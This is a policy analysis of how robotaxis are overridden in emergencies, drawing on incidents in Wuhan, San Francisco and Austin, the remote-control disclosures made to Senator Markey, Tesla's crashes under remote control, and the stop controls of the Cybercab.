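On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese technology company Baidu stopped in Wuhan because of what police called a "system malfunction". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), one passenger saw a message on the screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The passenger pressed an SOS button, heard that staff were on their way, and eventually got out alone. Others were afraid to leave cars that had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries.

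Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 cars, which would mean that roughly a tenth of it stopped. In San Francisco, the cars' automated driving systems (ADSs) kept working, and most cars drove on once they could. If the Wuhan malfunction disabled the ADS itself, as the message on the screen suggests, only a remote driver or someone at the scene could have moved the cars, and Baidu evidently could not get people to all of them quickly.

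On 4 July 2026, crowds leaving San Francisco's fireworks brought traffic to a standstill. Dozens of Waymos became stranded in the Presidio, a large park by the Golden Gate, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing. A driving override can't move a car with a flat battery, but Waymo might have kept the batteries from running out by withdrawing cars earlier or keeping more charge in reserve.

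Lautier reports in *Des robotaxis Waymo à court de batterie bloquent San Francisco* that Waymo had prepared for the evening by reducing its service near the waterfront and sending a representative to the city's emergency centre. The mayor considered this far from sufficient. He asked the state to require robotaxi companies to be able to clear a stuck vehicle from a traffic lane immediately, change routes and service areas in real time, share data on immobilised cars with local agencies, and prove that they can cope with large crowds.

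### Better driving and guaranteed help

Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. It said its cars had handled the great majority of dark signals and that it had already identified improvements. The city wants regulators to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with local agencies. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood also called for a remote workforce that can expand quickly in an emergency.

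Waymo has the better case on dark traffic lights. A car that crosses safely without asking is better than one that waits for even a quick answer, and staffing for the worst hour of the year would be very wasteful. But this remedy works only for problems that the company has recognised. Power cuts were foreseeable. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said "This is not an edge case" and pointed out that California loses power all the time. If Waymo's preparations fell short for a power cut, they will probably fall short for some less foreseeable events.

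Meeting the city's demand would also take fewer staff than it may seem, provided that the guarantee covers emergency services and not every hesitating car. Dispatchers made 31 calls in about five hours. If each had taken ten minutes to resolve, the calls would have kept roughly one person busy, and by the Erlang C formula a reserved team of four would have answered about 98% of them immediately. An earthquake would bring more calls, and in clusters, so a company would need some extra people it could call in, but still far fewer than the 60 assistants in the queue example. California has since required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

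Whoever answers the phone must still be able to get the car moving or send a crew, which has to travel through the same gridlock. Smith also points out that if the power cut had brought down all wireless communications, no assistant could have reached the cars. Waymo's new blackout notice would presumably not have reached them either, because the company sends it over a network. An ambulance crew stuck behind a robotaxi would then have to rely on whatever the car could do alone, or on someone at the scene being able to drive it away.

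## The Austin shooting of March 2026 and manual takeover by police

In Austin on 1 March 2026, a police officer climbed into a Waymo that was blocking an ambulance and drove it away. He reached Waymo's staff within about half a minute, without the long hold that one San Francisco dispatcher had faced during the power cut. The case therefore gives a fair idea of how long a manual takeover takes when someone answers the call.

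### What happened on Nueces Street

Shortly before 2 am, a gunman opened fire near a bar on West Sixth Street, in the city's nightlife district, killing three people and injuring 15. The first emergency call came at 1:58 am. An ambulance commander told city council members in April that about eight minutes after that call, a Waymo stopped in front of an ambulance in the middle of nearby Nueces Street, according to The Austin Chronicle.

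A rider near the shooting had ordered the car. Waymo says in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting* that the car found the road blocked, began a U-turn and "briefly yielded" when another ambulance appeared. It ended up sideways across the street. A bystander filmed the scene for nearly two minutes, and Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* timed the officer's actions from the video.

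| Step | Time taken | Time since the video began |
|---|---|---|
| Officer reaches the car | About 30 s | 0:30 |
| Officer contacts Waymo by scanning a QR code, gains access and gets in | About 30 s | 1:00 |
| Officer, talking with Waymo, disengages the ADS and drives into a parking garage | Nearly 1 min | Just under 2:00 |

The officer therefore needed about a minute and a half. Waymo says the whole episode lasted under three minutes, which is consistent with the video if the car stopped up to a minute before filming began.

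The ambulance turned around and took another route, so the takeover probably didn't help that crew, although it cleared the street for others. Robert Luckritz, the head of the local ambulance service, said "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes". He had no obvious reason to protect Waymo, and his judgement is the best evidence available. But the outcome depended on the ambulance having another way through.

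A second blockage may have been worse. Minutes later, firefighters who had set up a corridor for ambulances found four or five Waymos backed up at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances queuing behind them. Police and firefighters tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. City officials said that the blockage on Nueces Street had not affected patient care, but that statement was not about this second one.

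The two blockages called for different overrides. At Sixth and Guadalupe, the ADSs apparently still worked, so remote staff could get the cars going again. One officer driving away five cars in turn, at a minute and a half each, would have taken seven and a half minutes, plus the walk back each time. Manual takeover was better suited to Nueces Street, where an officer was already standing beside the one car that had to be moved.

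The manual takeover would not have been necessary if the cars had stayed away from the shooting. Austin expects companies to keep their vehicles about 1,000 feet (300 metres) from a major emergency. Council member Paige Ellis told FOX 7 Austin that Waymo took about half an hour to act on the dispatchers' request. Waymo replied that it set up avoidance zones as soon as it heard from the city and enlarged them as it learned the scale of the incident. Both accounts could be broadly true if the first zones were very small, and the ambulance commander said the zone was much smaller than the city expected. Even a prompt avoidance zone might have come too late for the car on Nueces Street, which blocked an ambulance only about eight minutes after the first call.

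### How a manual takeover works

Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) gives a five-step procedure for taking over the Jaguar I-PACE, the electric car that makes up much of the company's fleet.

1. The responder identifies the car by its white paint, roof sensors and company name, and looks for passengers.
2. The responder contacts Waymo through a 24-hour hotline, the QR code or a call from inside the car.
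3. The responder gives a name and agency and says which car is involved. Waymo's staff can ask for proof of identity.
4. Waymo's staff authorise manual mode. Until they do, the car ignores anyone who tries to change gear or switch it off.
5. The responder checks that the gears now respond, and drives.

The person who answers belongs to an "event response" team, which Axios reports is based in the United States and includes Waymo's most experienced remote staff. Ordinary remote assistants transfer responders to this team. Waymo can also send a roadside crew.

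A Waymo will not drive itself if a door is open, the car is in Park, the parking brake is on or an airbag has gone off. Responders can't use the gear selector or parking brake until Waymo has authorised manual mode, so opening a door is the practical way to stop the car driving off before they have reached the company. Waymo advises them to leave at least one door open until they have switched the car off. It also recommends putting chocks under the wheels, because the car can still roll.

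A firefighter can hold a Waymo in place without asking anyone, but needs the company's permission to drive it. This is because someone who wrongly gets manual control of a two-tonne vehicle can do more harm than someone who wrongly makes it block the road. In the Austin video, a bystander suggests getting into the car, which would have achieved little without Waymo's authorisation.

Because of this protection against theft, the takeover works only if responders have a phone connection and a member of staff is free. A special key, like those that firefighters use to control lifts, would work without either, but a city would need thousands of keys, and some would go missing. Waymo's fallback is for responders who can't reach the company in an emergency to move the car by whatever means are appropriate, which will probably damage its sensors. That may be good enough when a fire engine or tow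 truck is at hand, but a two-person ambulance crew would struggle to move the car. Step five is impossible in a car without a steering wheel, so those cars need some other arrangement.

According to the guide, Waymo also designed its cars to follow the usual instructions from first responders, which would make most takeovers unnecessary. The cars at Sixth and Guadalupe did not follow them. Lieutenant William White of the Austin police told the council members that officers had been noticing the problem since July 2023, and that the cars followed traffic lights more reliably than they followed officers' directions.

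### How often police and firefighters do this

Responders made at least three takeovers during the Austin shooting and the San Francisco power cut combined, according to Waymo, or at least five, according to San Francisco. These totals include only cars that responders moved themselves, and only cases that the company or a public agency has confirmed. Both are minimums from two events, so they don't show how often responders move robotaxis on ordinary days.

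Waymo's staff have to authorise manual mode, so the company should have a record of every takeover, which makes the gap between the two counts harder to explain. Responders may have pushed some of the cars, or the city may have counted more broadly. Futurism, citing the news site SFGATE, describes testimony that police had to help at four or more intersections. This help included phoning Waymo and calling a tow truck.

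Austin's public dashboard does not settle the matter either. By the April meeting, it had logged 248 incidents involving self-driving vehicles since 2023, and Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) counted 172 involving Waymo since July 2024. These totals come from reports that people submit and the city does not verify, and they mix stalls with collisions, near misses and failures to follow police directions. An entry might be a car that hesitated for a moment or something as serious as the Waymo that entered a fire scene in October 2025, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

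### The argument over roadside assistance

On 2 March, the day after the shooting, San Francisco's supervisors held their hearing on the power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, testified that police officers and firefighters were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", which she called untenable. Asked about relieving responders, Waymo's Sam Cooper said the company had helped train 1,000 of them in the city through an online course. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood objected that Waymo still expected responders to do the work and was offering to train them to do it better.

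Waymo replied in a statement to SFGATE that first responders had asked for the ability to move its cars. The company said it recognised the need but did "not seek to make it the default", and preferred the car to leave the traffic lane by itself.

These positions are more compatible than they sounded at the hearing. A fire captain can want the power to move a car blocking a hydrant and still object to using it every week. The two sides disagree about who should act first when a car stalls and nobody's life is at stake. Waymo's stated intent doesn't settle that, because a company can sincerely want fewer takeovers and still employ too few roadside crews to prevent them.

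### Whether the override moves costs to the public

Manual takeover does shift some of the work from the company to the police. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's cars stall 100 times a year in places where a person has to move them. Its own crew takes 25 minutes to arrive and costs $150 a visit. If police officers clear 60 of the cars at three minutes each, the company saves $9,000 and the police lose three hours. Traffic also moves sooner, but the company has less reason to hire crews or prevent stalls. The police may also lose those hours when officers are needed most, as in Austin, where the officer was moving a car during the response to a mass shooting.

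Withholding the override would be worse. The car would stay put until the ADS recovered or a crew reached it, and the public would face delays, as happened when a disabled Waymo held up an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut.

Training first responders may cost the public more than the takeovers do. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 first responders in person at over 150 agencies. If each session lasted an hour, that is 35,000 hours, mostly of publicly paid time, which equals the time needed for 1.4 million takeovers at the Austin officer's pace. Some of the training covers things a fire department would want to know anyway, such as battery fires. Still, the main cost of a rarely used override is probably keeping people ready to use it, and each additional company with its own procedure would add to that cost.

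A law can require the override and still leave most of the burden with the companies. Most importantly, it should require companies to clear their own vehicles within a set time, whether or not a police officer is nearby. Responders could then step in but would not have to. Companies should also report every manual-mode authorisation and how long it took, which would be easy because their staff grant each one. A common procedure for all companies would reduce the training responders need, and companies could pay for the hours that remain.

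Setting the right charge for each takeover is harder. A bill for 90 seconds of an officer's wages would be a dollar or two and change nothing, so a useful charge would have to reflect the possible harm from the delay. Ordinary traffic citations don't look promising. Austin's school district has issued Waymo at least 25 since August 2025 for passing stopped school buses, and the violations continued even after the company updated its software.

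Austin could not impose most of these duties itself, because a 2017 Texas law lets only the state regulate self-driving vehicles. Texas has since introduced rules that require companies to hold a licence and have an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). California goes further by giving responders a legal right of access to the vehicle.

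### The federal response

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) sent an open letter to developers of driverless vehicles. Jonathan Morrison, its administrator, wrote that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of such vehicles interfering with first responders by driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. He rejected the usual excuse that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases.'"

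How rare emergencies are depends on whether one counts them per car or across a fleet. A single car may go months without encountering a shooting or a large fire, but a fleet of thousands in several big cities almost certainly encounters emergency vehicles every day. A company that judges the need for an override by one car's experience will badly underestimate it.

Morrison called the failure a "functional insufficiency", an engineering term for a design that falls short even though nothing has broken. He asked companies to concentrate on fixing it and said NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to hear their solutions. Leong (2026), in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances*, describes the meetings as mandatory, but Morrison did not use that word. He threatened enforcement only in general terms. He demanded cars that recognise an emergency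 and get out of the way, but wrote nothing about hotlines or manual takeover. Meeting his demand would reduce the need for overrides but would not provide one when recognition fails.

NHTSA followed the letter on 30 July with a package of measures that mostly make deployment easier. It opened a public docket to collect evidence and comments for its first guidance update since 2017. The topics include remote assistance and interactions with emergency responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). NHTSA also began work on a national performance standard and allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years. These vehicles have no steering wheel for an officer to use. Guidance is not binding, but a bill introduced in Congress that summer would require emergency hotlines, geofencing and coordination with responders.

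The most concrete change so far is a recall Waymo filed with NHTSA on 19 November over how its cars respond to officers' hand signals at intersections. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that, in the crash that prompted the recall, a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a less reliable source, adds that the crash happened on 8 May, and that the officer had signalled the car to stop but it rolled forward once cross-traffic blocked its view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

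A car that reliably obeyed hand signals would have saved the firefighters at Sixth and Guadalupe several minutes and a phone call, but hand signals come with no identity check. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Waymo can question a caller before handing over manual control, whereas a car at a junction has to judge a stranger by appearance within a few seconds.

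## Remote movement controls held in reserve by Waymo and Tesla

The officer on Nueces Street could drive the Waymo away because he was standing next to it. On a freeway there may be nobody nearby, and walking up to a stopped car is dangerous. Waymo and Tesla have built ways for their staff to move a stuck car remotely. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used its system outside training. Tesla has reported three crashes under remote control.

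Much of the public information about these controls comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026, he sent 14 questions about remote staff to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, and all seven had replied by the end of March. The companies described their own products to a critic, so their letters are better evidence of how they designed the controls than of how well the controls work.

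### What remote staff can do

Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which makes driverless lorries, designed its automated driving system so that nobody can control the steering, brakes or accelerator remotely. Staff in Texas and Pennsylvania can only give the system information and advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver. If they don't answer a request, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

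May Mobility, a Michigan company that works with transit agencies, also doesn't give its staff access to the systems that control speed, braking and steering. They can suggest a driving choice or approve one the vehicle proposes, but the ADS can reject, adjust or delay it. Motional, Nuro and Zoox described similar limits. If Motional's staff can't solve a problem remotely, the car stays where it is and the company may send someone out.

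In Waymo's reply, its head of operations, Ryan McNamara, wrote that the company had not used remote driving and that no one could start driving its cars remotely. He then described an exception, a tool for a car that has stopped on a high-speed road in the lane next to the shoulder. A specially trained member of the event response team can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder.

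Waymo may have disclosed this tool a year earlier. Its *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, came with an updated passenger safety plan. A forum user, Zwuzelmaus, quotes the plan as describing staff who are "able to remotely move the Waymo AV under strict parameters". If the quotation is accurate, the tool was on the public record, although few people outside the commission are likely to have seen it there.

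Tesla's staff can do considerably more. Karen Steakley, a policy director at the company, wrote that they can reboot a car's systems, change its destination or "nudge" it a short distance forwards or backwards. If everything else fails, they can take direct control at up to 10 mph.

| | Waymo | Tesla | Aurora and May Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can move the vehicle | Specially trained event response staff in the United States | Remote operators in Austin and Palo Alto | No remote staff |
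| What they can command | Short forward movement at fixed steering angles | Nudges; direct control as a last resort | Nothing; they give advice or approval |
| Speed limit | 2 mph | 10 mph under direct control | Not applicable |
| Conditions | Car has stopped beside the shoulder of a high-speed road | Car is stationary, its systems are healthy, the connection is good and the ADS grants access | Not applicable |
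| Reported use | None outside training by February 2026 | Three crashes by July 2026; total uses undisclosed | Not applicable |

Tesla's direct control is clearly remote driving as SAE defines it. Waymo's tool is a borderline case, because the employee decides when the car moves but has little control over how it moves. The tool is an emergency override whether or not it counts as remote driving.

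Steakley's account is hard to reconcile with what Lars Moravy, another Tesla executive, told a Senate hearing on 4 February. According to Futurism (2026), Moravy said that the controls for going, stopping and steering sit in a central layer that "cannot be accessed from outside the vehicle". He may have meant that hackers can't reach that layer, or that remote commands pass through other software first. But a senator could easily have concluded that nobody at Tesla could drive its robotaxis remotely, although Tesla staff had already crashed two of them while doing so.

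### From the camera to the wheels

The letters describe different parts of the process, but together they show reasonably well how a remote movement command would reach a car.

1. The car stops, asks for help and sends video and data about its condition. At Tesla, a rider can also ask for help.
2. Software assigns the request to an employee. Both Waymo and Tesla require staff to prove their identity with a physical device as well as a login. Waymo also limits each account to the tools for which its holder has passed a certification test.
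3. The employee studies the scene and decides whether moving is safer than staying. She has only what the cameras and microphones provide, and she can't get out to look under the car.
4. The command travels to the car over an encrypted connection. May Mobility's system blocks commands that have expired, which would be an even more important safeguard for a company that allowed remote movement. An instruction to go may be right when the employee sends it and wrong three seconds later.
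5. The car checks the command. A Tesla has to be stationary, with a good connection and no serious faults, before it accepts direct control.
6. The car moves, and the employee watches on video that is already slightly out of date.

At Tesla, the ADS must also grant the employee access, and Waymo's tool prompts the car to move, so both controls seem to need at least part of the ADS to be working. If a fault shut the ADS down completely, as may have happened to Baidu's cars in Wuhan, someone would probably still have to go to the car.

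The connection can also fail while the car is moving. Waymo's cars can keep driving and find somewhere to pull over if they lose contact with staff, and Motional's do something similar. But these plans depend on the ADS being able to drive, and staff would use a movement control mainly when it can't. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a remote driver guiding a car through roadworks that its ADS cannot handle. If the link drops, the remote driver can no longer steer and the ADS is outside the conditions it was built for.

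Several of the same researchers had simulated the obvious fallback, braking in a straight line, on a city street with another vehicle following. They tried various braking rates and reaction times and concluded that braking this way could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can still make a suitable emergency manoeuvre, using a system built for that purpose. Engineers would then not have to prove that a mobile network will never fail, which is close to impossible.

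Moving at very low speed avoids much of the problem. With moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car stops in about 13 centimetres from 2 mph, 3.3 metres from 10 mph and 53 metres from 40 mph. When a car has just started to creep forward, the traffic behind it has usually stopped or gone round it already. Even so, if the link fails halfway through the move, the car could be left straddling the lane and the shoulder. Steakley did not explain what a Tesla does if it loses its connection under direct control.

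### How far a car travels during the delay

Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between its cars and its American centres, and about 250 milliseconds for its centres abroad. A car travels the following distances in those times:

| Speed | Distance in 150 ms | Distance in 250 ms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 13 cm | 22 cm |
| 10 mph | 67 cm | 1.1 m |
| 40 mph | 2.7 m | 4.5 m |

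Waymo's staff abroad cannot use the movement tool, so only the 150-millisecond figure at 2 mph reflects what Waymo says its staff can do. The 10 mph row assumes Tesla's delays match Waymo's, because Tesla did not disclose them. No company reported allowing remote driving at 40 mph.

The distances double when they include both sending the video and returning the command. If an employee in America also took 1.7 seconds to respond, as the Uber operator in Tempe did to brake, the car would travel about 1.8 metres at 2 mph before its brakes came on, and about 9 metres at 10 mph. At these low speeds, most of the distance comes from the person's reaction time, and little from network delay.

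Median delays also don't show how long the worst delays are. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), the report on the inquiry, gives worst-case delays of 500 milliseconds for May Mobility and 333 for Zoox. At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the car to the employee but only 80 to go back. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

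McNamara argued that delay matters much less for Waymo because the ADS keeps driving while it waits for advice, and that network routing matters more than physical distance. Waymo's American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's staff correctly replied that the delay for centres abroad is two-thirds higher, but an extra tenth of a second makes little difference when advising a stationary car. A shortage of staff, as in the San Francisco power cut, can add minutes to the delay.

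According to McNamara, Waymo designed its collision alerts to reach staff in about 100 milliseconds, but it also designed its cars to pull over after a collision whether or not staff have confirmed it. After a collision in San Francisco, Cruise's car pulled over with a woman trapped underneath it. Waymo's cars may well check for a trapped person first, but McNamara did not discuss this. If they don't, a fast alert is of little use, because the car won't wait for staff to act on it.

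### Tesla's three remote-control crashes

Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA are the best evidence of what can go wrong with remote driving. In July 2025, a safety monitor in an Austin robotaxi asked for help because the car would not move forward. A remote employee took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over the kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another remote employee took over a car in Austin after a request for help with navigation, and hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

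A Tesla employee was aboard in both cases and presumably had a better view than the remote operator. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the employee was behind the wheel. Neither car had passengers. Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control* says the employee in the July crash reported minor injuries.

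The third crash, in Houston in May 2026, happened while staff were helping a car out of a dead-end street. The car strayed onto a grassy slope, and as the remote employee tried to recover it, the car struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. The crash caused property damage but no injuries. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026), Tesla had only three active cars in the city at the time.

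Companies file crash reports only when something is hit, so every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision, as Electrek remarks. Employees may have freed anywhere from a handful to hundreds of other cars without trouble.

The reports do allow a rougher comparison. Three of the 22 crashes that Tesla had reported happened under remote control. If Tesla uses remote control as rarely as Steakley wrote, it must account for a tiny share of its robotaxis' mileage, so crashes per mile are almost certainly far higher under remote control than under the ADS. Part of the difference comes from where people use it, since a stuck car being manoeuvred around kerbs and barricades will hit things more often than one driving down an open street. But the screen and the delay very likely played a part too.

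### Whether to build the control at all

The argument for a reserve control is strongest on a freeway. Other vehicles can hit a stationary car at high speed, and a tow truck takes time to arrive and must then work beside that traffic. At 2 mph, a car covers 10 metres in about 11 seconds, which may well be enough to clear the lane. Steakley gave much the same reason for Tesla's control, which can let the company move a car without waiting for a first responder or its own field staff. It could also spare police officers some of the work that San Francisco's officials complained about.

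The most serious objection to a remote movement control is that an attacker who gets into the company's system might be able to use it to move many cars. Interiano made this argument for Aurora's design, which has no remote driving function for employees or outsiders to use. Encryption and careful logins make an attack harder, but leaving the function out is safer still. Some risk would remain, because an attacker who could install false software on the vehicle could perhaps add the function.

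Most of the evidence about these defences comes from the companies themselves. Moravy told the Senate that Tesla pays people to try to break into its cars. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, including its cybersecurity, in 2025 and found that it followed an industry guide to good practice. McNamara did not say whether the auditors had examined the movement tool.

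Another objection is that the operator has a limited view. In the Houston case, a driver who got out could have walked round the car and found the stump. Companies also risk coming to depend on remote driving when they should be improving the ADS. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for 90% of its remote interactions in 2022, but only about 6% after it improved how its cars change lanes and steer round things. Motional did not disclose the total number of interactions, but these shares suggest that better driving can remove a large category of requests.

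A 2 mph control seems clearly worth having for a car stuck in a freeway lane beside an empty shoulder, provided the company protects it well. The case is weaker on an ordinary city street, where pedestrians may be close to the car and a police officer or field crew can usually reach it. Tesla's wider control has already caused the kind of accident one would expect on such streets.

### Speed caps and the right to refuse

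A speed cap limits the harm from a bad command, whoever sends it. A car moving at 10 mph has 25 times the kinetic energy of the same car at 2 mph, because energy rises with the square of speed. But a low cap also means the car takes longer to clear a junction. Crossing one 30 metres wide takes 34 seconds at 2 mph and about 7 at 10 mph, which could matter if an ambulance is waiting.

All three Tesla crashes happened below the 10 mph cap, so it did not prevent them, though it probably limited the damage. A lower cap would have made the fence and barricade crashes milder. Any cap limits an attacker only if the car itself enforces it, because someone who bypasses the employee's software also bypasses a limit that exists only there. Low speed also doesn't make every movement safe, since a car can reach a railway line at 2 mph.

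The other common compromise is to let the car reject a remote assistant's advice. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an NTSB investigation gives some reason to doubt this. It found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's staff asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence or was looking at outdated video. The more basic problem is that the car's software requested help because it could not resolve the situation with confidence, which left it poorly equipped to detect a wrong answer.

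Letting the car reject more remote commands also has a drawback. Suppose a car stops in a freeway lane because its software has misidentified a plastic bag as a solid object. An employee sees the bag and tells the car to go. If the car can reject any command that conflicts with its own reading of the road, it will stay in the lane. Removing that ability would fix this case, but the car would then also drive forward when an employee has failed to notice a person lying in front of the bumper.

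A narrower veto would avoid the worst problems of both approaches. The car could accept the person's judgement about most objects but always stop if a separate, simple sensor detected contact or something very close in its path. This sensor would still sometimes block a useful movement, and it might also have missed the tree stump. At 2 mph, the car can stop almost as soon as the sensor detects something, so the sensor needs to trigger a stop only when an obstacle is very close. At 10 mph, it would have to do so from several metres away, where false alarms are more likely.

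### What "never used" can mean

McNamara's statement that Waymo's tool has "never been used outside of training" may mean that Waymo never needed it. The tool is only for a car that has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a high-speed road and cannot finish pulling over. If the cars nearly always reach the shoulder by themselves, several years could pass without the tool being needed. Even then, zero uses would set only an upper limit on how often the need arises.

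The need may also have arisen when Waymo's rules didn't allow staff to use the tool. Staff could have sent a tow truck because the car was one lane too far from the shoulder, or because a supervisor thought the risk was too high. The tool's narrow purpose also excluded most of the incidents that made the news. It was not meant for dark junctions in San Francisco or for the car stopped across Nueces Street. It also could not have reversed the car off the San Diego trolley tracks, since McNamara described only forward movement. Because cars can't get stuck on freeways they aren't allowed to use, California's ban on driverless freeway driving in November 2026 will make the count there even less informative.

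A company could also use a control without reporting it. There is no specific reason to suspect this of Waymo, which logs every interaction between its staff and its cars, but nobody outside the company has published a check of those logs. McNamara's statement also covers only the period up to 17 February 2026. Electrek reports that Waymo has never used the tool on a public road, which goes slightly further than McNamara did, because training could take place on a public road.

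Telling these possibilities apart would require Waymo to report how often its cars stopped in a freeway lane next to a shoulder and what its staff did each time. If there were ten such stops and staff never used the tool, that would suggest the tool was too restricted or staff distrusted it.

### What the companies withheld

Every company refused to disclose how often remote staff help its vehicles. Waymo and May Mobility called the figures confidential business information. Interiano wrote only that the frequency "varies". McNamara argued that a raw count of requests would be a poor measure of Waymo's driving, because the cars resolve the vast majority of them before anyone answers, and some concern matters as minor as whether the cabin is clean.

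He has a point about the raw count, but Waymo could have separated cabin checks from requests for a path round an obstacle. In Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*, Missy Cummings suggests a less flattering motive for withholding the numbers, which is that they would show "how not-capable these systems really are". A high number of requests could also come from a cautious company that programs its cars to request help in any uncertain situation, and outsiders can't tell which is true without the data.

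Markey also asked each company to describe any crash in which remote staff played a part. Motional answered that it had had none. Tesla's Steakley did not answer, and wrote that some of the information Markey wanted would reveal trade secrets. Tesla had already had the fence and barricade crashes by then. They became public in May 2026, when the company stopped redacting the accounts it files with NHTSA. Tesla had argued that publication would harm it financially, but according to Electrek, the accounts mostly helped its reputation, because inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes.

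Markey's staff also criticised Waymo for employing about half of its remote assistants in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them on local road rules and leaves the most complex tasks to its American team. The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention* argues that the alarm is overdone, since the ADS stays in control and often asks only multiple-choice questions. The school bus case shows that a wrong answer can still matter, but its effect doesn't depend on where the assistant works.

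On 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the findings and announced that he had asked NHTSA to investigate. He also promised a bill to set standards for remote staff's location and qualifications, the permitted delay and data reporting. For reserve controls, companies could be required to report only each use, with the reason, speed and outcome, and could keep their figures on ordinary advice private. Waymo has already volunteered the number of times it has used its movement tool, though in the same letter it refused to give its figures on ordinary advice.

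## Vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals

Tesla's Cybercab has two seats and a large touchscreen but no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla began charging for rides in it in Austin on 3 September 2026. Amazon's Zoox also runs a robotaxi without a wheel or pedals. The officer on Nueces Street could not have driven either vehicle manually, but some overrides don't need a steering wheel. A passenger can order a stop with a button, and a firefighter can hold a car still by opening its door.

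### How a passenger stops a Cybercab

Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) describes three ways for a rider to ask the car to pull over. The rider can touch "Pull Over" on the screen, use the phone app, or press a STOP button between the ceiling lights. The car then looks for a safe place at the side of the road. Finding one may take longer on a highway. The STOP button also ends the ride and connects the rider to Tesla's support staff.

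To stop the car in its lane, the rider has to pull the door lever firmly all the way up, which also releases the door. A light pull opens the door of a parked car but has no effect on a moving one. Unbuckling a seat belt may also end the ride. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) says to fire crews that the car parks when a passenger unbuckles, but Tesla tells riders only that misusing the belt might make the car pull over or cancel the trip.

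The STOP button is badly named. Most people would expect it to stop the car at once, but it sends the same request as "Pull Over". Tesla's rider guide reserves the button for emergencies on one page, but on another groups it with the controls for situations that are not immediately dangerous. A frightened rider will probably press STOP first and lose several seconds before realising that the car is still driving.

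Linking the immediate stop to the door makes sense because someone desperate to get out will reach for the door anyway, and the car should not keep driving while it opens. The release is also mechanical, so it works when the car has lost power. But the lever is a poor control for someone who wants to stop the car and stay inside. Using it can damage the trim, and if the car has no power and the window is up, the glass may shatter.

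Riders also have to find the lever and know that it has two stages. In July 2026, before the Cybercab carried paying passengers, NHTSA (2026) published a notice about mechanical door releases whose emergency controls are not "readily accessible and clearly identifiable".

### Pulling over or stopping at once

With moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, a car stops from 25 mph in about 21 metres and under four seconds. From 65 mph, it needs about 140 metres and nearly ten seconds, and is then stationary in fast traffic. An immediate stop on a city street therefore usually delays other drivers only briefly, but on a freeway it could cause a fatal rear-end crash.

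Pulling over is the better response to sickness, claustrophobia or a quarrel on any road. For smoke in the cabin, the best choice depends on the road. A rider on a city street should be able to get out within seconds. If a freeway has a shoulder, reaching it is usually worth the extra time. On a level crossing, the car should clear the tracks before carrying out any kind of stop request.

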